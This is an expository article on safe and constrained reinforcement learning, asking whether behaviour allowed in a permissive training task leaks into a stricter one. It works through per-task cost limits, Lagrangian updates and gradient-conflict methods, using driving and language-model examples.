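# Can permissive behaviour learned for one task leak into stricter tasks?

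## One model, several tasks, different limits

Developers often train one model on several tasks, which do not always allow the same behaviour. A model that has practised something in a task that allows it may start doing it in tasks that forbid it. This problem arises both in machines that learn control by trial and error and in language models.

*Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that has one safety threshold on an empty highway and another in a crowded urban area. The car can go fast on the highway, where there is little to hit, but the same speed is dangerous in the crowded area. An engineer could train several controllers and switch between them, but Yao and colleagues consider this wasteful because each controller needs its own driving data. Instead, a single controller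 learns to drive in both places.

A language model that writes fiction is in a similar position. It may voice a murderer in a novel, but it must not advise a user the way a murderer would. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, allows extreme gore in artistic, historical and some other contexts. It treats detailed instructions for dangerous or illegal acts differently, and prohibits a precise recipe for methamphetamine in any context. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lets an operator, a company that builds a product on the model, switch on depictions of violence for fiction writing, though the model may still hold back if the user appears to be a minor. Both limits can also apply in one conversation. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), which tests whether models keep to an assigned role, includes a game villain who must stay threatening and contemptuous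 throughout, but must de-escalate at once if the player gives a real-world safety signal, the word "lantern".

Companies also offer one model under two sets of rules. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable, the version open to all users.

Some rules hold for every task. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot, which should not break a plate whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Extra tasks help a model learn a shared rule like this, because each one provides more evidence of what the rule forbids. But when the limits differ between tasks, some of what the model learns on the permissive task is wrong for the strict one.

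### Reward, cost and limit

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. At each step the system observes its situation (the state), takes an action and receives a number (the reward) that scores how well the task is going. A rule called the policy picks the action. The policy is usually a neural network, whose adjustable numbers (the weights) determine how likely each action is in each state. Training changes the weights to increase the expected total reward.

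This scheme doesn't forbid any behaviour. An engineer can subtract reward for bad events, say 100 points for a collision, but this rarely guarantees that the agent will avoid them. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the agent may still choose the collision if it expects more reward elsewhere, or if the engineer has scaled the penalty badly. Safety researchers therefore keep a second number, the cost, which counts unsafe or forbidden events, and set a limit on it.

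The standard formalism is the constrained Markov decision process, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a limit d. For a policy π, let R(π) be the expected sum of rewards and C(π) the expected sum of costs, usually with a discount on later steps. The task is then to

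maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

A common way to solve this is to put a price on cost. The training procedure maximises reward minus λ times cost, where λ is the price, and it keeps adjusting the price by the rule

λ ← λ + α(C(π) − d),

where α is a small step size and λ never falls below zero. If the policy's cost comes out above the limit, the price rises; if the cost comes out below, the price falls. The price reacts to violations, so it does not prevent the first ones.

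The limit also applies only to an average. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of an industrial process that has to stay below a maximum temperature. A policy can meet this constraint on average over many runs and still overheat in some of them. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the same weakness by checking each action just before the system carries it out. Kushwaha and colleagues distinguish the average limit from the stricter requirement that cost stay below a bound at every step. An average limit may be good enough for hard braking in traffic, but for bomb-making instructions developers want something much closer to the every-step rule, so their target for the average rate of forbidden replies is zero.

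Stricter limits typically lower the reward, as Yao and colleagues note. This makes permissive training risky, because on the highway, behaviour that a stricter limit would rule out earns extra reward, and so training reinforces it.

Language models fit this scheme roughly. *Entropy Pacing Policy Optimization for Multi-Task Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a language model as one policy that learns several tasks, with or without an identifier for the current one. The state is roughly the text so far, and the action is what the model writes next. A natural cost is 1 for a reply that the rules forbid and 0 for any other reply, so the expected cost is the share of forbidden replies. When a request is forbidden, the model should usually refuse, perhaps while offering help that the rules permit.

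Much of a language model's training, however, is very different from a constrained decision process. Developers first train the model on a vast amount of text, then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as dialogues in which the model speaks as a given character. Supervised fine-tuning of this sort makes the example replies more probable. It normally includes no cost or limit, so any limit the model respects must survive from earlier training or come from other examples in the set. Findings about driving policies and simulated robots therefore apply only loosely to fine-tuned language models.

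Fine-tuning can change all of a model's weights or only an adapter, a small set of added weights that developers train while keeping the original ones fixed. Removing the adapter restores the original model, but while it is active, it normally affects responses to both strict and permissive prompts. Fine-tuning on role-play data can make a model less safe or help protect it. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) cites earlier work on the safety risks of role-play fine-tuning, then uses fine-tuning to give a model a deliberately safe persona that protects against prompts designed to make it break its rules.

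### Leakage as a difference

Leakage is a rise in forbidden behaviour on the strict task that training on the permissive task causes. Because the definition contains a cause, one model is not enough to measure it. Let A be the training procedure, S the training material for the strict task and P the material for the permissive task. Then A(S, P) is the jointly trained model, and A(S) is a comparable model that never saw the permissive task. With C as the expected cost on the strict task alone,

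leakage = C(A(S, P)) − C(A(S)).

A value of zero means the permissive task made no difference. The value can also be negative. For example, highway driving might teach a car to steer better, so that it hits fewer things in town.

The formula adapts one for negative transfer, which occurs when training on one task worsens performance on another. In *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018) complained that researchers described it only informally, without specifying a baseline. They define the negative transfer gap as the expected error on the target task when an algorithm trains with the additional data, minus the expected error when the same algorithm trains without it. They insist on the same algorithm because comparing with the best possible single-task method would mix the effect of the data with the effect of the method.

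Differences between training methods can be large enough to look like leakage. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) tested several methods on six simulated control tasks, all with a cost limit of 20. On the Goal task, the final cost ranged from 8.20 with one method to 26.97 with PPO-BT. Anyone who compared a jointly trained PPO-BT policy with a strict-only policy from the more cautious method could report nearly 19 points of "leakage" that had nothing to do with a second task.

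The same figures show why a violation alone doesn't prove leakage. PPO-BT exceeded the limit on Goal, and by more on the Push task, where its cost was 28.21, although no looser task was involved. It had failed to learn the limit. A hypothetical jointly trained policy might also have a cost of 27 against a limit of 20. Leakage would be 15 if the comparison policy's cost were 12, but only 1 if it were 26, and in that case the method would need fixing whatever the other tasks were. Leakage can also occur without a violation. If a joint policy had a cost of 18 and the comparison policy had a cost of 6, leakage would be 12 even though the joint policy stayed within the limit.

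The timing of an evaluation can also produce a false alarm. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) trained policies for simulated robots under velocity constraints, using the kind of penalty on cost described above. In one task, two agents shared control of an ant-like robot's eight actuators. The robot's cost was zero after 100,000 interactions, then grew as the policy used the slack under the limit to earn reward. It exceeded the limit between 700,000 and 900,000 interactions, then came back under it. An evaluation at 800,000 would have found a violation even though no permissive task was involved. Evaluating two otherwise comparable models at different points in training could similarly create a difference that looks like leakage.

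Lower reward on the strict task is different from leakage. Most work on negative transfer measures only performance. *ForkMerge* (2023) compares a jointly trained model with one trained only on the target task. That is the right pair of models for detecting leakage, but the paper compares their performance, which doesn't show whether forbidden behaviour has increased. A car that has also trained on highways may handle town traffic clumsily and arrive late without endangering anyone, which is negative transfer without leakage. If it instead arrives early because it speeds past pedestrians, highway behaviour has leaked into its town driving, but its reward has gone up, so anyone who looked only at the reward would mistake the leakage for an improvement.

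Reward can be low without interference from another task. In the experiment with the uniform limit of 20, returns on Push and on another task, Button, fell to near zero for every method because the limit was too tight for those tasks. Strict training can also worsen performance on a permissive task. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that safety training weakens a language model's portrayal of villains, whose deceit and cruelty the fiction needs. This makes the model less useful to a novelist, but it does not increase forbidden behaviour.

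Forgetting is harder to separate from leakage, especially in language models. Further training on almost anything may make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, because it changes weights that refusal depended on. If refusals drop after developers fine-tune a model on villain dialogue, the villain content may have contributed nothing. A copy given the same amount of further training on harmless material is therefore a better comparison than the original model, because ordinary forgetting affects both fine-tuned models and largely cancels when their refusal rates are compared.

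### Two possible causes

If leakage remains after such a comparison, there are two broad explanations for it, and they call for different remedies.

The model's input may not identify the current task. A policy, usually written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in state s. If the car's camera shows an open lane and nothing in the input distinguishes highway from town, the policy must give the same probabilities in both places. Training then produces one way of driving for that scene, which will probably be too fast for the town if the highway supplies most of the data or most of the reward. The natural remedy is to train π(a|s, i), where i identifies the task. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (2026) does this by appending a label to the state, a row of zeros with a single 1 in the position of the current task.

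A language model often gets the equivalent information from the prompt, for instance from a system message that sets up a game. This signal is much less clear than a row of zeros, because a user can wrap a real request for a poison recipe in a short story. The prompt then looks like the permissive task but contains a request that the strict task forbids.

Even if the model has the information, the tasks may interfere because they share weights. Each update that makes the car faster on the highway also changes weights that help set its speed in town. *Sharing to learn and learning to share* (2021), a review of several ways to reuse learning across tasks, observes that even related tasks may have contradictory requirements, so improving on one can hinder another. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) explains that shared weights settle on a poor compromise when the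 tasks need different internal representations, and that a task with far more data dominates the updates. Both works are about performance and neither counts forbidden acts, so it takes separate evidence to show that the same mechanism leads to more forbidden acts on a strict task.

Leakage is not inevitable when tasks share weights, because a large enough network could in principle learn both policies and use the task label to choose between them. Whether ordinary training produces such a network has to be tested, and may depend on how often the training data includes similar scenes with different task labels and different correct actions.

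An experimenter can begin to tell whether leakage comes from missing information or shared weights by adding a clear task label and training again. If the leakage disappears, missing information was probably the cause. If it persists, shared weights become the more likely cause, although the network may have learned to ignore the label. Giving each task its own weights, with a reliable switch between them, would remove both causes, so it might well stop the leakage without showing which one was responsible.

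## Setting a separate limit for each task

An engineer who trains one policy on a permissive task and a strict task must first decide how to set the cost limits. The simple option is to limit the average cost over both tasks, which makes the problem a single constrained decision process with one penalty weight on cost. The alternative is to give each task its own limit and its own penalty weight.

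Suppose the two tasks occur equally often, and the permissive one allows an expected cost of 60 while the strict one allows 10. The pooled limit is then 35. A policy with a cost of 50 on the permissive task and 20 on the strict task averages 35, so it passes, even though its cost on the strict task is twice that task's limit. Being 10 under the limit on the permissive task offsets being 10 over on the strict task, where cost does much more harm.

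Further training under the pooled limit will not correct the strict task's excess cost. The penalty weight on cost changes in proportion to the violation, and the pooled violation is zero, so the weight does not change. Both tasks share that weight, so the policy learns to incur cost wherever it earns the most reward. With separate limits, each task has its own weight. Suppose both weights are 0.5 and the step size is 0.01. The permissive task has a cost of 50 and a limit of 60, so its weight falls to 0.5 + 0.01 × (50 − 60) = 0.4. The strict task has a cost of 20 and a limit of 10, so its weight rises to 0.5 + 0.01 × (20 − 10) = 0.6. The next policy update then penalises each unit of cost on the strict task 1.5 times as heavily as on the permissive task.

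A pooled limit protects the strict task less as that task becomes rarer. If nine episodes in ten come from the permissive task, the pooled limit is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 10 = 55. A policy with a cost of 50 on the permissive task and 100 on the strict one would still pass, even though 100 is ten times the strict task's own limit.

In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in language models and called it "safety compensation". They used a learned cost model that gives unsafe replies a positive score and safe replies a negative one, and they required the average score to be no higher than zero. A language model that scores −10 on one prompt and 5 on another meets this limit, although its second reply is unsafe. In one experiment, they started with a model whose average was already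 below the limit even though nearly half its replies were unsafe. More training under the average limit did not make it safer.

Peng and colleagues replace each negative cost with zero, so that a very safe reply cannot offset an unsafe one. Training then scores safe replies on helpfulness alone and adds a penalty for unsafe ones. They compared this with training under the average limit on Llama3.2-3B, a small language model. The average limit produced a mean cost of −6.92, well below zero, but only 76.74% of replies were safe according to the cost model. With the new penalty, 91.46% were. GPT-4, used as a second judge, rated fewer replies safe in both cases, at 45.91% under the average limit and 68.60% with the new penalty.

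All the prompts in that experiment had the same limit, so it didn't test leakage, but it does show that scores below the limit on some prompts can hide violations on others. Scoring every forbidden reply 1 and every other reply 0 removes the negative scores. But if the pooled limit is set above zero to allow some forbidden replies on the permissive task, the model could still give those replies on strict prompts.

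An engineer could go further and set a limit for every state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a single global constraint cannot guarantee safety in any particular state. It also warns that using a neural network to learn a separate Lagrange multiplier for each state makes the multipliers and the cost swing more during training. One limit per task is a compromise between a global limit and a limit for every state, and it is enough when the rules differ only between tasks.

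### The constrained multi-task problem

The theory of separate limits comes mainly from constrained reinforcement learning. Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2024), in *Natural Policy Gradient and Actor Critic Methods for Constrained Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, consider N tasks and a single policy π. Let V_i(π) be the expected discounted reward on task i, and V_0(π) the average of these values over all tasks. Their problem is to

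maximise V_0(π) subject to ℓ_i ≤ V_i(π) ≤ u_i for every task i.

On task i, the policy must achieve at least the lower bound ℓ_i and at most the upper bound u_i. An upper bound is unusual for a reward, but it is the right kind of limit for a cost. Zeng and colleagues bound the same quantity that they maximise, so their formulation doesn't contain a separate safety cost. To add one, an engineer can give each task a cost C_i and require C_i(π) ≤ d_i. This is an ordinary constrained decision process with several constraints, the general form that *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also studies.

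To solve the problem, Zeng and colleagues fold the bounds into the objective. The result is the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ, ν) = V_0(π) + Σ_i [λ_i(V_i(π) − ℓ_i) − ν_i(V_i(π) − u_i)].

The Lagrange multipliers λ_i and ν_i cannot be negative. λ_i grows when the value of task i is below its lower bound, which gives the task more weight in the policy update. ν_i grows when the value is above its upper bound, which reduces that weight. The total weight of task i is 1/N + λ_i − ν_i. If ν_i is large enough, the weight becomes negative and training pushes the task's value down. With separate costs, the Lagrangian is V_0(π) − Σ_i ν_i(C_i(π) − d_i), and ν_i is the penalty per unit of cost on task i.

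Training alternates between updating the policy to maximise L and updating the multipliers to minimise it. The method is called "primal-dual" because the policy is the primal variable and the multipliers are the dual variables. One round goes as follows.

1. Evaluate the current policy on each task. This gives V_i, and also Q_i(s, a), the expected discounted reward on task i after taking action a in state s and then following the policy.
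2. Update the policy. Each state and action has an adjustable number θ(s, a), and the policy picks action a with probability proportional to exp θ(s, a). Add α Σ_i (1/N + λ_i − ν_i) Q_i(s, a) to θ(s, a), where α is a step size.
3. Update the multipliers with a second step size η. Subtract η(V_i − ℓ_i) from λ_i and add η(V_i − u_i) to ν_i, then clip both to the range between zero and a fixed cap.

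Suppose there are three tasks, all multipliers are zero, and the first task has a value of 4 against a lower bound of 5. With η = 0.1, its multiplier λ rises to 0.1 and its weight rises from 0.33 to 0.43. The next policy update then puts a little more emphasis on actions that are good for this task. If the value stays below 5, λ keeps rising.

Zeng and colleagues tried the method on three small mazes. In each, an agent must get from the top left corner to the top right by one of four bridges. The best bridge is the first in maze 1, the second in maze 2 and the third in maze 3, while the fourth is acceptable in all three. Reaching the target earns a reward of 10 in maze 1, 100 in maze 2 and 1,000 in maze 3. Without bounds, maze 3 dominates the average because its reward is so large, so the best policy takes the third bridge and does very badly in the other two mazes. With lower bounds of 5,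 50 and 500 on the rewards, the policy switched to the fourth bridge and met all three bounds. The experiment concerns reward rather than forbidden acts, but it shows how maximising an average can produce poor results on some tasks for the benefit of another, and how separate bounds prevent this.

### When the method is guaranteed to work

The guarantee depends on Slater's condition, which requires the bounds to leave some room. There must be a single policy that satisfies all of them at once with a margin ξ greater than zero:

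ℓ_i + ξ ≤ V_i(π) ≤ u_i − ξ for every task i.

If some policy has a cost of at most d_i − ξ on every task i, where d_i is the task's cost limit and ξ > 0 is a margin, then the problem has strong duality. This means that the best value achievable within the limits equals the value of the Lagrangian at the best multipliers, so replacing the limits with multipliers doesn't change the best value. The condition also keeps the best multipliers finite, though a smaller margin may require larger ones.

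A limit of zero on forbidden replies breaks Slater's condition, because no policy can go below zero. Peng and colleagues make a similar point about requiring every reply to be safe, so they use a penalty that can only grow, up to a cap, rather than a true Lagrange multiplier. To stay within the theory, an engineer could set a small positive limit, provided some policy can get clearly below it.

Zeng and colleagues prove that if the algorithm can compute every value exactly, the error after K iterations is of order K^(−1/2). The error includes the reward lost compared with the best permitted policy and the amount by which the bounds are broken. In practice, an algorithm has to estimate the values from experience, and the error is then of order K^(−1/6) times log K. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the error takes 4 times as many iterations in the exact case and 64 times as many with estimates.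 The error guarantee also gets weaker with more tasks.

The proofs assume that the tasks have the same states and dynamics and differ only in reward. Without this assumption, gradient methods may miss the best policy even with no bounds. Driving on a highway and driving in a town don't satisfy it, because pedestrians step into the road only in town. A language model comes closer, because adding a word to a text works the same way in a novel as in a conversation about medication. But its tasks start from different prompts, while the proofs assume that every task starts from the same distribution of states. The basic version of the method also stores a separate number for every state and action, which is impossible for all the texts a language model might read.

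### When the policy cannot tell the tasks apart

The policy in this theory receives the state but not the task. If the states, dynamics and costs are also the same, the policy must have the same expected cost on both tasks. With limits of 60 and 10, that cost can be at most 10 if the policy is to meet both. The policy therefore misses any extra reward it could have earned by using the other 50 units that the permissive task allows.

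A pooled limit is worse for safety here because it would allow the policy a cost of 35 on both tasks, which is 25 above the strict task's limit. Separate limits replace this leakage with excessive caution on the permissive task, which is usually the better mistake.

The same act may also count more against the limit in one task than in the other. If a minute of fast driving counts as 1 on the highway and 5 in town, the limits allow 60 fast minutes on the highway but only 2 in town. A car that cannot tell the highway from the town must keep to 2 fast minutes in both. In general, the binding limit is the one that permits less of the behaviour, which need not be the one with the smaller number.

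*Contextualize Me* (2022), which studies agents whose environment varies, proves a more general result without safety limits. For any two versions of an environment, either one policy is best in both, or the best policies differ in at least one state. In the second case, an agent that cannot tell which version it is in must do worse than the best policy in at least one of them. In the mazes, for example, the agent knows its position but not which maze it is in, so it must cross the same bridge in all three. If it knew the maze, it could take the best bridge for each one and collect more reward while still satisfying every bound.

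If the cost on the permissive task ends far below its limit while the penalty weight on the strict task is high, the policy may be unable to tell the tasks apart. Weak training or conflicting updates to shared weights could produce the same pattern, so an engineer would need to run the same test with a task label to check.

If every state includes a label that stays fixed throughout an episode, the two tasks become separate parts of one larger process and can have different dynamics. The exact version of the result still holds for this larger process. The version with estimates does not directly apply, because it assumes that one long run keeps visiting every state, and a run with the highway label never reaches the town. Some methods also give the policy the limit itself as an input.

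### Where the guarantees stop

The bounds above describe an average over all the policies that training passes through, but developers normally use the last one. The difference matters because, as Lu and colleagues note, the best policy under a cost limit generally has to be random. Suppose a car can drive fast at a cost of 20 or slowly at a cost of 0, and the limit is 10. The best permitted policy drives fast half the time. But driving fast is always better until the penalty on cost reaches a certain level, after which driving slowly is always better. The penalty and the policy can therefore swing back and forth around that level. The policies may average out to the right mixture even if the last one always drives fast, which incurs twice the permitted cost.

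Developers could keep every intermediate policy and pick one at random for each use, but this takes a lot of memory, and any one of those policies may badly violate the limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) raises the same problem for language models and describes averaging a large model's parameters as impossible. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) give a simple example in which no fixed weighting of the rewards leads to the best constrained policy. They let the policy observe the multipliers, which keep changing while it acts.

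Lu and colleagues instead add a bonus for randomness, so that each set of constraint weights has exactly one best policy, and they prove that the final policy then converges. In a test with only two actions, the older primal-dual method kept oscillating, while a version of their method settled on a policy with no violation. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes a different correction to the updates for language models. The proofs by Lu and colleagues and by Zeng and colleagues both cover policies stored as tables and policies whose log-probabilities depend linearly on fixed features. In the linear case, Zeng and colleagues' result leaves some error if the features cannot represent the values exactly.

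Neither result covers deep networks. However, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) bounds the loss from using a parametrised policy by how closely that policy can approximate the ideal one. A flexible enough network could therefore come close to the best permitted policy, but training may not find the parameters that achieve this.

In practice, policies trained with a cost limit often exceed it. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested five standard methods on simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. Only one of the nine combinations of method and task they reported had an average cost within the limit. On the task PointGoal1, the three methods that earned the most reward had average costs of 47 to 52, about twice the limit. Each policy had learned a single task, so the excess cost was not due to leakage from another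 task.

The one combination that complied, a method called CPO on PointGoal1, earned a reward of only 2.9, against about 25 for the three best methods. Its cost averaged 19 across all episodes but 139 in the worst tenth. Separate limits do not rule out such episodes, because each limit still applies to an average over its task's episodes. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) instead gives the policy its remaining cost allowance for the current episode and penalises it once the allowance runs out.

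An obvious precaution is to train with a limit lower than the real one. Tetteh and Fleming found that, on two simulated locomotion tasks, this brought the worst tenth of episodes within the real limit without ruining the reward. On PointGoal1, however, stronger constraints of several kinds, including a version of the Sauté method, drove the reward towards zero and still left the worst episodes far above the limit. They think this happened because a policy can control its worst episodes only if it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. A policy may be unable to do that in a town task with hazards everywhere, whatever limit the engineer sets.

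The guarantees also permit violations during training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* why the usual update to the Lagrange multiplier, the weight on the cost penalty, produces so many. The multiplier equals its starting value plus a constant times the sum of all past violations, so it responds late. The cost may stay over the limit for a long time before the multiplier is high enough to bring it down. The multiplier then stays high until enough slack has accumulated to lower it, so the cost overshoots in the other direction too.

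Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happened with four learning algorithms on two simulated driving tasks. With the usual update, the violation rate during training was 55–81% on one task and 64–81% on the other. Their own update, which estimates disturbances as they arise and tightens the limit gradually, reduced the rates to 29–47% and 34–71%. A car that learned on real streets would commit these violations among pedestrians, even if its final policy kept to the town limit.

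## Predicting how training on one task changes another

A penalty weight on cost rises only after the policy has broken a limit. An engineer can get an earlier warning from gradients, which measure how a small change in the policy's parameters would change the reward and cost of each task. Before applying an update from highway driving, the engineer can use them to check whether it would raise the cost in town.

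Let θ be the list of all the policy's weights. The gradient of the strict task's cost, ∇C, is a list of the same length, and each entry gives the rate at which the cost rises as that weight increases. Training on the permissive task adds ηg to the weights, where g is the update direction and η is the step size. For a small step,

C(θ + ηg) ≈ C(θ) + η⟨g, ∇C⟩.

The inner product ⟨g, ∇C⟩ is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The permissive update raises the strict task's cost if this sum is positive and lowers it if the sum is negative.

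Suppose the policy has only two weights, with g = (1, 1), ∇C = (0.8, −0.2) and η = 0.1. The inner product is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the strict task's cost rises by about 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. To prevent this, the engineer can remove the part of g that points along ∇C:

g′ = g − (⟨g, ∇C⟩ / ‖∇C‖²) ∇C.

Here ‖∇C‖² = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, which gives g′ ≈ (0.294, 1.176). The inner product of g′ with ∇C is zero, so the projected step has no first-order effect on the strict task's cost. But the model learns the permissive task more slowly. If g is the gradient of that task's reward, the projected step raises the reward by about 0.147, compared with about 0.2 for the original step.

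### Where the estimate goes wrong

The formula ignores curvature. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 6 in every direction. This adds ½ × 0.1² × 6 × ‖g‖² = 0.06 to the effect of the original step, so the loss rises by 0.12, twice the estimate. The projected step, which should have been harmless, raises it by 0.044. Smaller steps make the estimate more accurate because the curvature term shrinks with the square of η.

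The optimiser can also undo the projection. Adam, a widely used optimiser, rescales each weight's update according to the recent size of that weight's gradient. On its first step, it moves every weight by about the same amount, so it turns (0.294, 1.176) back into (1, 1) and the loss rises by 0.06 despite the projection. An engineer should therefore project Adam's update rather than the gradient that goes into it.

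Rare violations cause a different problem, because reinforcement learning usually estimates ∇C from sampled behaviour. If a language model refuses all 1,000 forbidden requests in a sample, every cost is zero, and so is the estimated gradient. The formula then predicts no leakage from any update. The engineer could instead write some forbidden replies and compute the gradient of their log-probability. This would show whether an update makes those replies more likely, but it may miss others the engineer did not think of.

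### Gradient conflict and negative transfer

*CRLoMTL* (2026) describes a negative inner product between the gradients of two tasks' losses as a common indicator of conflict between the tasks. The sign is opposite in the driving example because g is the direction in which the weights move, and training moves them against the gradient of the loss.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, argued that conflicting gradients alone do no harm, since following the average gradient still improves the average over tasks. They expected damage when the conflict coincides with high curvature and a large difference in gradient size. One task then dominates the update, and the first-order estimate overstates how much that task improves and understates how much the other worsens. Even a step that lowers the average loss as intended can raise the loss on the strict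 task.

The PCGrad method compares the gradients of each pair of tasks. If two gradients conflict, it projects each onto the plane at right angles to the other, then combines the results. In the driving example, lowering the town cost can serve as the second task, with update direction −∇C = (−0.8, 0.2). PCGrad changes the highway update to (0.294, 1.176), as before, but also changes the town update to (−0.5, 0.5), which lowers the cost by 0.05 per step instead of 0.068. Changing the town update protects the highway reward but slows the safety improvement, so an engineer who cares mainly about the limit should project only the highway update.

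Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, proposed a different rule, CAGrad. Let g_i be the direction that improves task i and g_0 the average of these directions. CAGrad chooses the update d that solves

max over d of min over i of ⟨g_i, d⟩, subject to ‖d − g_0‖ ≤ c‖g_0‖.

CAGrad searches near the average update for the one that most helps the task that improves least. The constant c, between 0 and 1, sets how far the chosen update can be from the average, and c = 0 gives the average itself. Liu and colleagues prove that CAGrad still converges to a stationary point of the average loss, whereas PCGrad can stop at any point where no small step would improve every task.

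CAGrad doesn't guarantee that the worst-off task improves. If the highway gradient in the example were three times as large, (3, 3), a step of size 0.1 along the ordinary average would raise the town cost by 0.056. CAGrad with c = 0.2 would still raise it by 0.024, while c = 0.5 would lower it by 0.024. Liu and colleagues chose c by the average training loss and used 0.2 on one of their image datasets. A value of c chosen for average performance may therefore be too small to keep a strict task within its limit.

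In simulation, both methods reduced negative transfer. Meta-World is a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a door or pressing a button. Yu and colleagues found that a single policy trained normally learned fewer than half of the tasks in both the 10-task and 50-task versions. With PCGrad, it learned all of the 10 tasks and about 70% of the 50. Training a separate policy for each task worked as well, but needed about 2 million more samples for the 10 tasks and 15 million more for the 50.

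Liu and colleagues obtained lower success rates for PCGrad, 72% on 10 tasks and 50% on 50 tasks. CAGrad reached 83% and 52%, while separate policies reached 90% and 74%. Even with CAGrad, sharing one policy across 50 tasks reduced success by 22 percentage points.

An average can also combine a gain on one task with a loss on another. In an experiment with indoor photographs, Liu and colleagues compared training one network jointly on three tasks with training a separate network for each. Joint training reduced the error in estimated depth from 0.675 to 0.549 but increased the mean error in surface angles from 25.0 to 28.2 degrees. CAGrad reduced the angle error to 26.3 degrees, which was still worse than the separate network, yet its average loss of performance over all measures was only 0.20%. The separate networks had a simpler architecture, so these differences are not due only to sharing.

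### Newer evidence on interference

Later work has improved on these methods, at least in speed. *T3S* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses the task label to generate a mask that selects features from a shared network, and trains more on tasks with low or slowly rising success. On Meta-World's 10 tasks with fixed goals, it succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 89% for CAGrad, the newest method in the comparison. On 50 tasks with random goals, CAGrad did slightly better, at 67% against 65%, but each update took 27.8 seconds, compared with 1.23 seconds for T3S. Because T3S selects tasks for extra training by success rates alone, it could spend more time on a permissive task with no check on how this affects the cost of a strict one.

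The form of the input also affects interference. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) trained agents on a mixture of environments in two versions with the same rules, one with images and one that replaced the images with text. Training on the mixture instead of a single environment reduced performance by 1.3% in the text version and 10.7% in the image version, where some pairs of environments had strongly conflicting gradients. If the same holds for safety limits, testing for leakage with text descriptions of driving may underestimate leakage in a car that uses cameras.

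In language models, how much training on one task interferes with another depends on the training method. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) derives the expected inner product between two tasks' gradients under supervised fine-tuning and under GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several replies to a prompt relative to one another. GRPO causes much less interference because its relative scores remove a component that all the replies share, which supervised fine-tuning doesn't do. Supervised fine-tuning on villain dialogue may therefore disturb other tasks more than reinforcement learning on the same fiction would. But the analysis doesn't show whether the disturbance makes a model more or less likely to give forbidden replies.

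Joint training can do harm even when the inner product of two tasks' gradients is near zero, so an engineer still has to measure the effect after training. In the experiments on metal alloys, joint training worsened predictions even though the gradients were almost at right angles. The cosine of the angle between the gradients for resistivity and hardness was −0.0002. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* attributes the harm partly to this slightly negative value, but it seems far too small to explain much. The paper also suggests that the shared network settles on a poor compromise, which is more plausible.

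The opposite result is also common. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) trained networks to classify two overlaid images at once, tasks that conflict only weakly. Joint training beat separate training, and a method that doesn't rely on correcting conflicts matched or beat the gradient methods designed to correct them. Such corrections also don't show in advance which tasks will be compatible. *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations* (2026) points out that PCGrad and CAGrad mainly act once conflict has appeared.

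### Gradient methods with cost limits

None of those experiments included a cost limit. *Safe and Balanced* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) combines conflict-averse updates with such limits. Its algorithm estimates every reward and cost in each round. If all costs are within their limits, plus a small tolerance, it takes a step similar to CAGrad's and restricts how much the policy may change. If a cost is too high, the algorithm uses that round only to lower it. There is no penalty weight to tune. For policies stored as tables, Gu and colleagues prove that the expected violation is at most a tolerance that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds.

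Gu and colleagues tested the method on six kinds of simulated robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Each robot had two or three rewards and one cost. For example, the half-cheetah was rewarded for running at a target speed and saving energy, and its cost was the distance between its head and a target height. The humanoid was rewarded for moving forward and standing tall, and its cost was the energy it used. The limits on cost per step were 0.1 for the half-cheetah, 0.9 for the humanoid, 0.03 for the walker and the hopper, 0.49 for the pusher and 0.049 for the swimmer. Gu and colleagues report that rewards improved while the policies stayed safe, but in most tasks they did not start enforcing the limit until after 40 epochs of training.

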